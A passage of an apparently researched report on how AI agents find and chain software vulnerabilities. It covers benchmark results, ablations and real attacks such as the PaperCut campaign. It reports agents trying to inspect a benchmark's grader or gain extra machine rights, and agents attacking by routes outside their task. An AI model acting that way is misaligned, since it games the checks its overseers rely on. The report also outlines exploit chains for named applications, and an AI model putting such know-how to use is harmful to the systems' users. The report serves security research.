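ChainAgent recovered more components and links than Codex with all three models that both systems used. With DeepSeek, it recovered 4.4 times as many links. With GLM, it recovered more links only because it had found more components to connect, and it was no better than Codex at connecting them.

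### Who decided what there was to find

The figure of 307 depends partly on the tools' own output. Wang and colleagues built their reference graph from everything that ChainAgent and Codex had reported in any run, plus flaws that earlier researchers had documented. Codex then tried to write a proof of concept for each candidate. The researchers ran the successful ones by hand, and where Codex had failed, two of them read the code to decide whether the candidate was real.

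This is a reasonable way to handle applications for which nobody has a complete list of flaws, but the 307 components leave out any that no tool reported and nobody had documented. ChainAgent therefore probably found less than 42% of the true total. The method may also favour ChainAgent over Codex, because ChainAgent's three main runs helped determine the list, together finding 234 of the 307 components.

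The same overlap shows that using several models helps. The three runs had only 52 components in common, and each found at least 38 that the other two missed. Cloudflare had switched between models in its harness for the same reason.

All three shared models are "Flash" versions, the smaller and cheaper models in their families. The researchers did not pair ChainAgent with GPT-5.4, and Codex did worse with GPT-5.4 than with any of the Flash models, although a stronger model would be expected to do better. It is therefore unclear how much a more capable model would gain from ChainAgent's graph. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the much longer WordPress chain with a page of instructions and no such graph.

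Comparing ChainAgent with systems other than Codex is harder still. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that their evaluation methods were often not comparable. ChainAgent uses yet another set of measures, and its developers have withheld its source code to limit misuse.

### Removing one part at a time

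To find out which parts of the design matter, Wang and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and repeated the test with DeepSeek.

| Version | Relevant components found, of 307 | Links recovered among those found |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 129 | 185 of 223 (83%) |
| Without hints for finding flaws | 119 | 120 of 156 (77%) |
| Without hints for finding gadgets | 113 | 152 of 177 (86%) |
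| Without gadgets | 99 | 68 of 103 (66%) |
| All flaws first, planning afterwards | 86 | 13 of 61 (21%) |
| Without preconditions and capabilities | 79 | 12 of 54 (22%) |

ChainAgent works fairly well without the hints from the 386 chains, though removing the hints for gadgets cut the number of gadgets it found from 32 to 17. Removing the explicit preconditions and capabilities reduced its results far more. The agents then had to guess which components might go together, and they recovered 12 links instead of 185.

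The version that looked for all the flaws first is the most interesting because it resembles how many organisations work, where an audit produces a list of flaws and somebody then considers what an attacker could do with them. This version did not discard flaws that seemed too weak to matter on their own. It still used the precondition model and could search for gadgets during planning, but it could not return to the code to look for another flaw when a chain turned out to need one. On the choir's website, an audit might find the page preview but overlook the message archive. The planner would then find nothing on the list that provides the administrator access the preview requires, and it would stop.

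The complete version, which uses a goal-directed search, found 108 flaws that could contribute to code execution, and the list-first version, which uses an ordinary audit, found 79. Only 50 of these flaws were in both sets, with 58 found only by the complete version and 29 only by the list-first version. A defender with the resources for both would therefore have reason to run both.

The researchers attribute the weaker results to separating discovery from planning. That explains why this version missed components, but the drop in links is harder to explain, because the 21% covers only links between components it did find, and it used the same method to match them. Perhaps the agents describe a flaw's capabilities less usefully when they examine it without a goal in mind, though the experiment does not test this.

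### False links and the cost of searching

In the DeepSeek run, 9 of the 145 flaws and 1 of the 33 gadgets that ChainAgent reported were false positives. The GLM run was much less reliable, with false positives making up 47 of its 171 reported flaws and 16 of its 50 gadgets.

False links matter more because a single one breaks a chain. Of the links ChainAgent proposed between genuine components, 86% were correct with DeepSeek and 66% with Qwen. If errors were independent, all three links in a three-link chain would be correct about 64% of the time with DeepSeek (0.86³) and 29% with Qwen (0.66³). With DeepSeek, Codex proposed far fewer links than ChainAgent, and 95% of them were correct.

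ChainAgent does not test the chains it builds. It only reads code, whereas Cloudflare's agents and Mythos Preview also ran it. The researchers tried adding an agent that set up each application and tested an exploit, but this took over an hour on average, too long to repeat for every component and link. It also risked filling the agent's context with failed attempts. ChainAgent's chains are therefore detailed hypotheses that people or other agents must check.

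Producing those hypotheses for the 15 applications took 447 million tokens with DeepSeek, or about 30 million tokens and half an hour per application. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. More than 99% of the tokens were input, mostly code and notes that the model read, some of it many times. Wang and colleagues do not convert this into money, and their figures do not include checking the results.

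With DeepSeek, Codex used half as many tokens as ChainAgent but found so few links that it used more per correct link, about 5.2 million compared with ChainAgent's 2.4 million. With Qwen, ChainAgent gained less from its extra tokens. It used eight times as many as Codex and found 17 more relevant components, though it recovered more than twice as many links. Codex stopped sooner in every comparison, so part of ChainAgent's lead may reflect a longer search.

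### Thirty more applications

The researchers also ran ChainAgent on the latest versions of 30 popular PHP applications, this time with any serious harm as the goal. It found 20 flaws in seven of them. These formed 13 chains, nine of which led to remote code execution. The researchers confirmed all the flaws and chains by running them and reported them to the developers. ChainAgent found nothing in the other 23 applications, but this is weak evidence that they are safe because it had missed a lot in the earlier test.

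Nine of the 13 chains use a functional gadget, compared with one in eight of the public chains the researchers had studied. ChainAgent looks for gadgets deliberately, which may explain the difference. Four of the chains consist of a single flaw and a gadget, so an analysis of only combinations of flaws would exclude them.

According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of four of the seven applications have fixed the flaws. One of the four is Open Web Analytics, which measures website traffic. Its settings page did not restrict which settings a user could change. An attacker whose account had permission to edit settings could change both the location of the error log and a name that would appear in an error message. The application's normal logging would then write the attacker's text to a file that the web server would run, provided the server allowed PHP files to run from that location.

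The chain in TeamPass, a shared password manager, lets an attacker steal passwords rather than run code. When someone uploads a file of passwords to import, TeamPass gives the upload a number but does not record who uploaded it. The attacker, another user with permission to import, must learn that number and supply it before the owner finishes the import. The ordinary import feature, which is the gadget in this chain, then places the owner's passwords in the attacker's personal folder and gives the attacker the keys to read them.

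Paymenter, billing software for hosting companies, had five flaws that combined into three chains. In the shortest, the first flaw widens the permissions of an access key, the second lets the attacker use those permissions to raise their role, and the third lets someone with that role run code through the extension system. The other two chains start with the same two flaws and reach code execution through email and product templates.

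Wang and colleagues list the type of each of the 20 flaws but not their individual severity ratings, so we cannot tell from their results how many of the chains consist of flaws that an organisation would have put off fixing. The types suggest a mix of severities. A flaw that lets anyone with a sufficiently powerful role run code could score high by itself, but a settings page that is too permissive towards people already trusted to edit settings might not.

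## How far models get from a bug to full control

ChainAgent never runs the chains it proposes, so its results are weak evidence of whether an agent could execute one. Other tests measure this directly by giving an agent a real flaw that has since been patched and checking how far it gets towards running its own code on the target. Most supply a single flaw, so they measure how well a model builds primitives and joins them more than whether it can recognise that two separate minor flaws can be combined.

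### Sixteen abilities in five tiers

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the V8 sandbox and the other usual defences switched on. These are hard targets, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw against the version of V8 in use, even if the flaw is already public. The agent gets a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, then has 300 turns to write an exploit.

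Lee and Brumley check for 16 abilities, which they group into five tiers.

| Tier | Abilities | What the agent must show |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flaw | 2 | Its test runs the code that the patch changed |
| Triggering the flaw | 3 | The vulnerable version misbehaves and the patched one does not |
| Primitives inside the sandbox | 4 | It can read, write and forge data in the sandbox's memory |
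| Primitives outside the sandbox | 5 | It can read and write any of the program's memory and get past address randomisation |
| Control | 2 | It can redirect the program, then run its own code |

The first tier mostly requires reading the patch, which shows where the flaw is. Many patches also include a test that triggers it.

Reaching the last tier means controlling the V8 process, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking over one browser tab. Chrome keeps each tab inside a second, outer sandbox, so an attacker would need at least one more step to control the computer.

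### A grader that is hard to fool

ExploitBench grades every attempt automatically, without a human or model judge. To prove it can read memory, an exploit must return a random number that the grader has hidden there. The grader repeats the test three times with memory arranged differently, and the exploit must pass every time. To prove it can run its own code, an exploit must make the operating system rename part of the running program to a random string, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do.

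Agents tried methods that would have passed a weaker grader, but none earned credit. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, which stops working as soon as memory is rearranged. In 19 other cases, an agent tried to inspect the grader or gain extra rights on the test machine.

The flaws are public, and there are public write-ups of some of them, so a model may remember techniques from its training data. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled this out, though an exploit copied with its original addresses would fail.

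An agent keeps credit for each ability it has shown, even if its next submission loses that ability. The middle tiers therefore show that it made parts of an exploit, possibly in separate programs, and only the last tier shows that the parts worked together.

### Where models stopped in May 2026

Lee and Brumley tested nine models, giving each three runs per flaw and counting the best result. The table covers five of the models and shows how many of the 41 flaws each one took to each tier in the main setting.

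| Model | Reached | Triggered | Inside sandbox | Outside sandbox | Control | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

Mythos Preview, the only one of the nine models that was not public, ran its own code with each of the 18 flaws in its "control" column. GPT-5.5 redirected the program once but did not get its own code to run.

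In a second setting, the harness nudged agents that were stuck, stopping early or running out of turns. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 16 flaws in this setting, and on 21 when Cheng and colleagues combined the results from both settings. Some of that increase comes from having six tries instead of three.

Nudging helped some models and hurt others. With it, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox for 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. In OpenAI's own harness, Codex, GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one flaw for $17.80, the paper's only case of code execution by a public model. A week later, Cheng and colleagues reported two such cases on the benchmark's public scoreboard.

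The public models did best on flaws in V8's support for WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser. These flaws involve a small, self-contained part of the engine. The type of flaw mattered much less for Mythos Preview, whose 18 successes included only six on WebAssembly flaws.

In one case, Mythos Preview succeeded with a plan that two experts, Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit for the same flaw, had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex. The earlier public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview's worked almost every time.

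### From one step to the next

The counts can be turned into the chance of completing each step, given success at the one before.

| Step | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw, then trigger it | 37 of 41 (90%) | 27 of 41 (66%) |
| Build primitives inside the sandbox | 35 of 37 (95%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Get outside the sandbox | 21 of 35 (60%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Take control | 18 of 21 (86%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

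Leaving the sandbox was the hardest step for Mythos Preview too. Lee and Brumley's counts give it a success rate of 60% when measured by flaw. They report the rate as "essentially 1", but they calculated that figure using only the 21 flaws for which the model did leave the sandbox, so it was almost certain to be close to 1. Measured by run, the rate is 41%, since 99 runs produced a primitive inside the sandbox and 41 produced one outside it.

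They also argue that the public models lacked reasoning ability, not time. Their better evidence is that stalled runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left instead of clustering at the turn limit. They also say each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but their averages don't support this. Mythos Preview needed 139 turns on average for its first primitive inside the sandbox and 206 for its first outside it.

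### Why small improvements add up

A chain fails if any of its steps fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step:

P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an agent completes each step of a five-step chain 80% of the time, it completes the whole chain about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 95% per step, it completes the chain about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The improvement looks modest when measured on single steps, but it more than doubles the number of finished exploits.

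This calculation assumes that the steps are independent but, like repeated attempts, they are often linked. An agent that has misunderstood the flaw will probably fail at several steps, while a reliable primitive makes all the later steps easier.

The rates in the table above do not depend on this assumption, because each covers only the flaws that got through the previous step. Multiplying Mythos Preview's four rates gives 18 of 41, or 44%. One weak step can lower the overall rate considerably. If Mythos Preview had left the sandbox 95% of the time, with its other rates unchanged, it would have taken control in about 70% of cases.

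Retrying has a similar effect to improving the model. If an agent completes a step 80% of the time, allowing one independent retry raises that to 96%. With a retry allowed at each step, five such steps all succeed about 82% of the time. This is one reason it helps so much to let an agent test each primitive before going on to the next.

### ExploitGym

ExploitBench covers one program in depth. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026; a different team from ChainAgent's) covers many more targets but records only whether the final exploit worked. Of its 898 patched flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch.

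Each target holds a secret that the agent can read only by running code with rights it should not have. Obtaining the secret counts as a capture, and a capture counts as a success only if a model also judges that the agent used the flaw it was given. In the main test, agents had two hours per flaw, and defences such as address randomisation and the V8 sandbox were off.

| Model | Successes | All captures | Successes kept with defences on |
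|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws (17%), but nobody knows how many of them can be exploited, so the best possible score may be well under 100%. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12.

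The comparison isn't entirely even. According to the paper, Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and only a Claude model judged them. In a check against human reviewers, that judge made two mistakes in 58 cases, both times crediting an agent that had used a different flaw. Errors that rare would not change the overall pattern of results.

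Extra time helped mainly the stronger model. With six hours per flaw, Opus 4.6 had nearly all of its successes within 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding new ones well after two hours. Two hours is short for this kind of work, since in ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took just over two hours on average to get outside the V8 sandbox in the runs where it succeeded.

### Captures by another route

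In 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 captures, the agent reached the secret without properly using the flaw it had been given. The same was true of 90 of GPT-5.5's captures and 21 of Opus 4.6's.

Usually, the agent found a more useful flaw near the supplied one, such as one in similar code with weaker checks, and switched to that. More rarely, it concluded that the supplied flaw could not be exploited and searched the program for something else. A few agents ran the program on many automatically generated inputs to see what would break.

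These captures are the part of ExploitGym most like a real attack, since an attacker has no reason to stick to one flaw. They suggest that correctly judging a flaw "not exploitable" is weaker evidence of a program's safety than it seems, because an agent investigating that flaw may find an exploitable one nearby.

Not all of these results show that models found new flaws, because the targets are old versions of well-known software and the agents may already have known of other flaws in them. The judge rejected exploits copied from public ones.

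### With the defences back on

Wang, Schiller and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the standard defences on. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120, and Opus 4.6 on none. The defences may not account for the whole drop, since the same agent does not succeed every time and some repeat attempts might have failed anyway.

The surviving exploits mostly used known weak points in the defences. Some agents got past address randomisation by overwriting only part of an address and guessing the few bits they didn't know. Others used places where the V8 sandbox was known to leak. This is a form of chaining because it combines the original bug with a weakness in the defence.

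A bug can be more serious than it first appears. Google's automated testing had found an input that crashed V8 only in a version built for debugging. In the normal version, the same input caused a harmless error message, so anyone rating the flaw by its visible effect would have given it a very low priority. GPT-5.4 worked out that a different kind of object would trigger the underlying mistake in the normal version too. This gave it an out-of-bounds read, which it extended until it could read any of the program's memory and finally run code. GPT-5.4 could no longer complete the exploit with address randomisation and the sandboxes back on.

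The researchers got all these results through special access that removed the companies' usual safeguards. When they restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. In 88% of cases, the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

### Two Firefox exploits and 181

The most striking results come from the Firefox comparison mentioned earlier, which predates both benchmarks. Carlini and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

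The 181 are successful attempts, not different flaws, so a few easily exploited flaws could account for many of them. "Several hundred" is also too vague to calculate precise rates from the counts. The ratio of about 90 to 1 is therefore a poor measure of how much more capable Mythos Preview is in general. On ExploitGym, which counts each flaw once, the ratio between the same two models was about 10 to 1.

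### From patch to exploit

In June, Anthropic tested how quickly models could turn newly published patches into exploits. Xiao and colleagues used the 21 Windows flaws described in the section on Anthropic's exploits, along with 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which they ran outside the browser. The agents saw the changed code but not the bug report or the developers' test.

| Target and model | Patches | Flaws triggered | Full exploits |
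|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Mythos Preview | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Firefox, Opus 4.8 | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| Windows, Mythos Preview | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| Windows, Opus 4.8 | 21 | 15 | 0 |

As in ExploitBench, the models triggered fairly similar numbers of flaws but differed widely in how many exploits they finished. On Firefox, Mythos Preview completed exploits for 8 of the 14 flaws it triggered (57%), while Opus 4.8 did so for 2 of 11 (18%).

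Mythos Preview was also more consistent. Xiao and colleagues gave it 50 attempts at triggering each Firefox flaw, and it triggered seven of the flaws on every attempt. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did this for only one flaw.

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them to users, and the median delay for these patches was 19 days. An attacker working at this speed could have had an exploit weeks before users had the update. On Windows, where the agents had no source code, the slowest of the eight exploits took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

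These times are the best of three attempts, and the Windows times exclude about two hours spent preparing comparisons of the old and new versions. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone attacker with no special expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. This goes slightly beyond what the experiment showed, because specialists built the harness and set up the test machines. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker would still have to find vulnerable systems, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

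### One unknown flaw, several defences

Public models had already shown some of this ability in January, on an easier target. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan describes giving agents a single flaw in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. One of his own agents had found the flaw, and no exploit for it existed, so the models could not have memorized one.

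Heelan set six tasks with different goals and combinations of defences. Agents using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote more than 40 different exploits between them. GPT-5.2 solved all six tasks and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most tasks took less than an hour, and a full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

In the hardest task, the agent had to write text to a file. Heelan had removed all of QuickJS's file functions, and a sandbox stopped the agent from starting another program. Address randomisation was on, and the processor checked return addresses, which blocks return-oriented programming. GPT-5.2 linked seven ordinary function calls through the code that runs when a program exits. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the three other agents that ran at the same time.

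Heelan points out that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that the agents exploited known gaps in the defences instead of discovering new ones. Later results support his point about simplicity. In Anthropic's June test, Opus 4.5 could trigger only 2 of the 18 Firefox flaws, and triggering a flaw is easier than exploiting it.

He expects attackers' computing budgets to matter more than the number of skilled people they employ. This should apply wherever an agent can search freely and check its own answers, as it can when writing an exploit against a private copy of the target. He is less sure that it applies to moving through a victim's network, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the attack.

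### Starting with the flaw in hand

Giving a model the flaw removes much of the work of building a chain. Mythos Preview was not told which flaws to combine when it built the Linux chains described earlier, and neither were the agents that found the WordPress chain. ChainAgent's results suggest that finding the components can be the larger obstacle, since even its best run missed more than half of the known ones.

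Cheng and colleagues ran one test, SCONE-bench, in which the model must find the flaws itself. The test uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and the agent must exploit a flaw in each contract to steal its money in a simulation. With up to eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, for a simulated total of $35 million. But these were separate thefts, and the score does not show how many flaws each one needed.

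A benchmark for chaining minor flaws would have to give agents a large program with several flaws that achieve little separately, without revealing which ones can be combined. None of these tests does that. A high score on ExploitBench shows that a model can build an exploit once it has a usable flaw, which is the later part of the job.

### Scores since May

The May results now serve as a baseline. According to the research group Epoch AI, older benchmarks had become too easy to separate the leading models, which made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look more alike than they were. With ExploitBench and ExploitGym included, Epoch AI's combined cybersecurity index shows a large jump in exploit development with Mythos Preview.

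Several stronger models have followed. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that Mythos 5, released in June, scored 78% on ExploitBench. This score is not directly comparable with 18 of 41, because ExploitBench also awards partial credit. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal security tests.

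Some newer models are still better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reported in July that Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic said it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, so this gap is partly deliberate.

Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws in Anthropic's test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. The test measures finding flaws, not exploiting them. Neither Mythos 5.2 nor OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a widely reported ExploitBench or ExploitGym score yet.

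The May finding that public models almost never reached full control is also dated because more capable models have since become public. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. By July, a model available through a $200 subscription had built the WordPress chain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, and its safeguards block requests to write exploits.

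## Evidence of use in real attacks

Researchers ran the experiments so far on machines set aside for the purpose. It is harder to establish what attackers do with AI against real victims. Whether attackers use AI at all is a separate question from whether they use it to combine minor flaws, but the two are easy to confuse.

Attackers have used AI agents in real attacks. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a remark by John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. In one attack earlier this year, agents helped the attackers break into a cloud system, then plan and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

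In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. Google inferred that a model had helped from signs in the code, including textbook formatting and an invented severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit widely, but mistakes in how they set it up probably hindered them. An attacker who bypasses the second factor normally still needs a password, so this exploit would have been only one step in an attack, but Google described a single flaw rather than a chain of flaws.

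### Disclosures double

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, compares statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives the main figures. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers had already exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 11 to nearly 18.

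Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, not to a large number of new zero-days. They raise the possibility that attackers find it easier to have a model compare the old and new versions of a program than to search for unknown flaws.

The types of flaw are changing too. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovered lead to remote code execution. AI-discovered flaws are more likely to do so than other flaws, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). Part of the reason may be what people ask the models to look for. Anthropic's team, for example, concentrated on memory errors and prioritized severe findings.

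These statistics could easily hide a chain. The official record for WordPress's batch flaw describes the whole chain, so anyone counting flaws by type would put it in the most dangerous group without learning that the attack also needed another flaw.

### What the 1% figure measures

In July, the security company VulnCheck had published a more reassuring figure. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counted 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI and could confirm that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws was about the same. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.8% to 2.2%, so the comparison is rough.

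The 1,061 flaws came from Garrity's list of Project Glasswing findings and from a research project at Berkeley. Both depend on somebody crediting AI with the discovery, so the total leaves out flaws that companies fixed without an announcement and any that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

The exploitation rate can depend heavily on the denominator. Anthropic had by then reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing. Of these, 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one. That is 0.8% of the published CVEs but only 0.004% of the findings, many of which attackers had no way of knowing about.

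Exploitation also takes time to appear in the records. Among flaws that VulnCheck knew attackers had exploited, the median delay between publication and the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. A flaw published in June had been public for at most 30 days when the half-year ended. The 1.3% will therefore probably rise as more evidence comes in, even if attackers do nothing differently. The same is true of flaws found without AI, but the AI discoveries are probably newer on average, so the delay may hide more of their exploitation.

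Even if this figure were perfect, it would not measure chaining, because it is based on how flaws were discovered, not how attackers used them. If an attacker's agent combined two flaws that people had found by hand, neither flaw would be among the 1,061.

Garrity concludes that AI currently helps defenders strengthen software more than it helps attackers find flaws first. VulnCheck's other numbers support that narrower point. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The number exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200 while the number of new CVEs kept growing.

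VulnCheck recorded nearly 500 exploited flaws in six months, compared with Google's 141 in eight months. Much of the difference is probably because Google counted only flaws disclosed this year, while VulnCheck also included older ones.

### An agent that went looking for famous flaws

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to watch an attacker's agent at work because the agent made a mistake. When its operator told it to start a file server, it started one in the operator's home directory, which exposed the operator's access keys, target lists and session logs to the internet.

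The operator was a Chinese speaker who used a DeepSeek model in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that had a CVSS score of 9.8. The agent downloaded a public exploit, found 84 Langflow servers online and identified one running a vulnerable version. But the exploit also required either automatic login or the identifier of a public workflow, and neither was available on the target.

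When a precondition was missing, this agent looked for a different product to attack, whereas ChainAgent would have looked for something to supply the precondition. It compared ten families of software by how many copies were online, then looked through public exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub, sorted by popularity. It chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, because the exploit was popular and the flaw had a severity score of 10.0, a rating meant to help defenders decide what to fix first.

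The n8n exploit was a chain of two flaws that someone else had already built and published. The first flaw, rated 10.0, lets an attacker read files on the server, and the second, rated 9.9, lets them escape a sandbox and run code. The agent found 25,209 n8n servers in China, sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and identified three with vulnerable versions. The chain also required a form that accepted uploaded files without a login. The agent scanned more than 50 other servers for such a form and had found none by the end of the recovered log.

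The damage Unit 42 could confirm came from attacks the operator carried out by hand. The operator stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a networking product, and ran commands on 11 servers through a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool. Both flaws had a severity score of 9.8. The lowest score on Unit 42's list of flaws the operator used or prepared to use was 7.5, which is still rated high.

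Only the targets' settings stopped the agent, so Unit 42 considers its failure a narrow one. Exploit chains exist to supply such missing preconditions, but the log shows no attempt to do so. Attackers may not need chains of minor flaws while critical flaws are so easy to find, or this model may have been unable to build such a chain. One session is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Unit 42's statement that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes is harder to accept, because the agent probed only about 40 addresses.

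### The PaperCut campaign

The confirmed attack that most closely resembles AI agents chaining flaws targeted PaperCut, software that schools and companies use to manage printing. On 31 August 2026, an attacker set agents to work on two PaperCut flaws. By the evening of 2 September, they had broken into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, according to the security company GreyNoise.

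The scores for the two PaperCut flaws come from Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026). PaperCut has since patched both. GreyNoise gives no scores for the Windows flaws in the last row. The attacker used those flaws against some victims who had left them unpatched since 2021.

| Flaw | CVSS score | What the attacker needed | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-81578, missing authentication | 8.8 (high) | Access to the server over a network | The ability to change PaperCut's settings |
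| CVE-2026-82078, unsafe code loading in the database connector | 9.4 (critical) | Control of the database settings | Remote code execution |
| CVE-2021-42278 and CVE-2021-42287, in Windows networks | Not given | A foothold on the victim's network | Administrator rights over the whole network |

The first two flaws form a chain, but neither is minor. The attacker also did not need a minor flaw to gain more privileges on the server, because PaperCut normally runs with full privileges on Windows.

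AI probably did not work out how the two flaws fit together. Other attackers had used the pair as zero-days in late August, before PaperCut released its first patches. When the agents began, they downloaded PaperCut's advisory, compared patched and unpatched versions of the program, and searched the internet for public exploits. Rapid7 noted that same day that Metasploit could already test for the chain. The agents still had to produce a working exploit, and they ran code on a victim's server in Australia just under four hours after starting with an empty workspace.

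A second security company, Blackpoint Cyber, found the attacker's files in an open web directory. The company's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes notes in which an assistant recorded finished work, obstacles and next steps for a later session. The notes mention requests from a "user" and a scan that the user interrupted. GreyNoise's timeline also shows that the system asked for permission to continue about 80 minutes after the start. A person therefore chose the target and intervened during the attack, while the agents did much of the programming, testing and sorting of victims. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mainly reduced the human effort involved, and that the techniques were familiar.

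The agents followed up on failed attacks more persistently than most human attackers would for a target like a school's print server. One of their files sorted 291 unsuccessful targets by cause. In 161 cases, the attack seemed to reach its trigger but did not produce the expected output. In another 60, the code ran but failed to create an administrator account. The file subdivided those 60 by cause, such as denied access or a server not running Windows. The attacker's tools could process 200 targets at once and return to the unfinished ones for up to 100 rounds.

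Once the full campaign began, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They had much less success moving through the victims' networks. GreyNoise saw them gain administrator rights over the whole network at only 12 organisations, although the attacker had not yet followed up on every server. These results are consistent with Heelan's earlier suspicion that moving through a network would be harder to automate than writing an exploit. In at least one case, Cloudflare's web application firewall, which filters out malicious requests, stopped the attack at the start.

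The agents also broke into organisations in China, Brazil and South Africa, which were on the attacker's list of 28 countries to avoid. GreyNoise does not know why. Blackpoint Cyber found that the attacker changed the exclusions during the campaign, so inconsistent lists may be part of the reason.

### Exploits generated from patches

In September, Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. It reported one in November, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). Google's researchers found a framework called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. Whenever developers announced a patch for one of several popular web applications, the framework compared the code before and after the patch. If it found a likely flaw, it had a language model write an exploit and then ran the exploit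 without human approval.

The same server held data from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing backdoors, so some of the data may have come from more ordinary attacks.

This is good evidence that attackers have automated the step from patch to exploit, which Anthropic's researchers had timed in the laboratory, but much weaker evidence of chaining. A patch reveals the flaws its developers thought worth fixing, and an agent that works through patches one by one has no particular reason to consider how an old, minor flaw might contribute to an exploit. It could still find a chain when a single update fixes two linked flaws, as WordPress 7.0.2 did.

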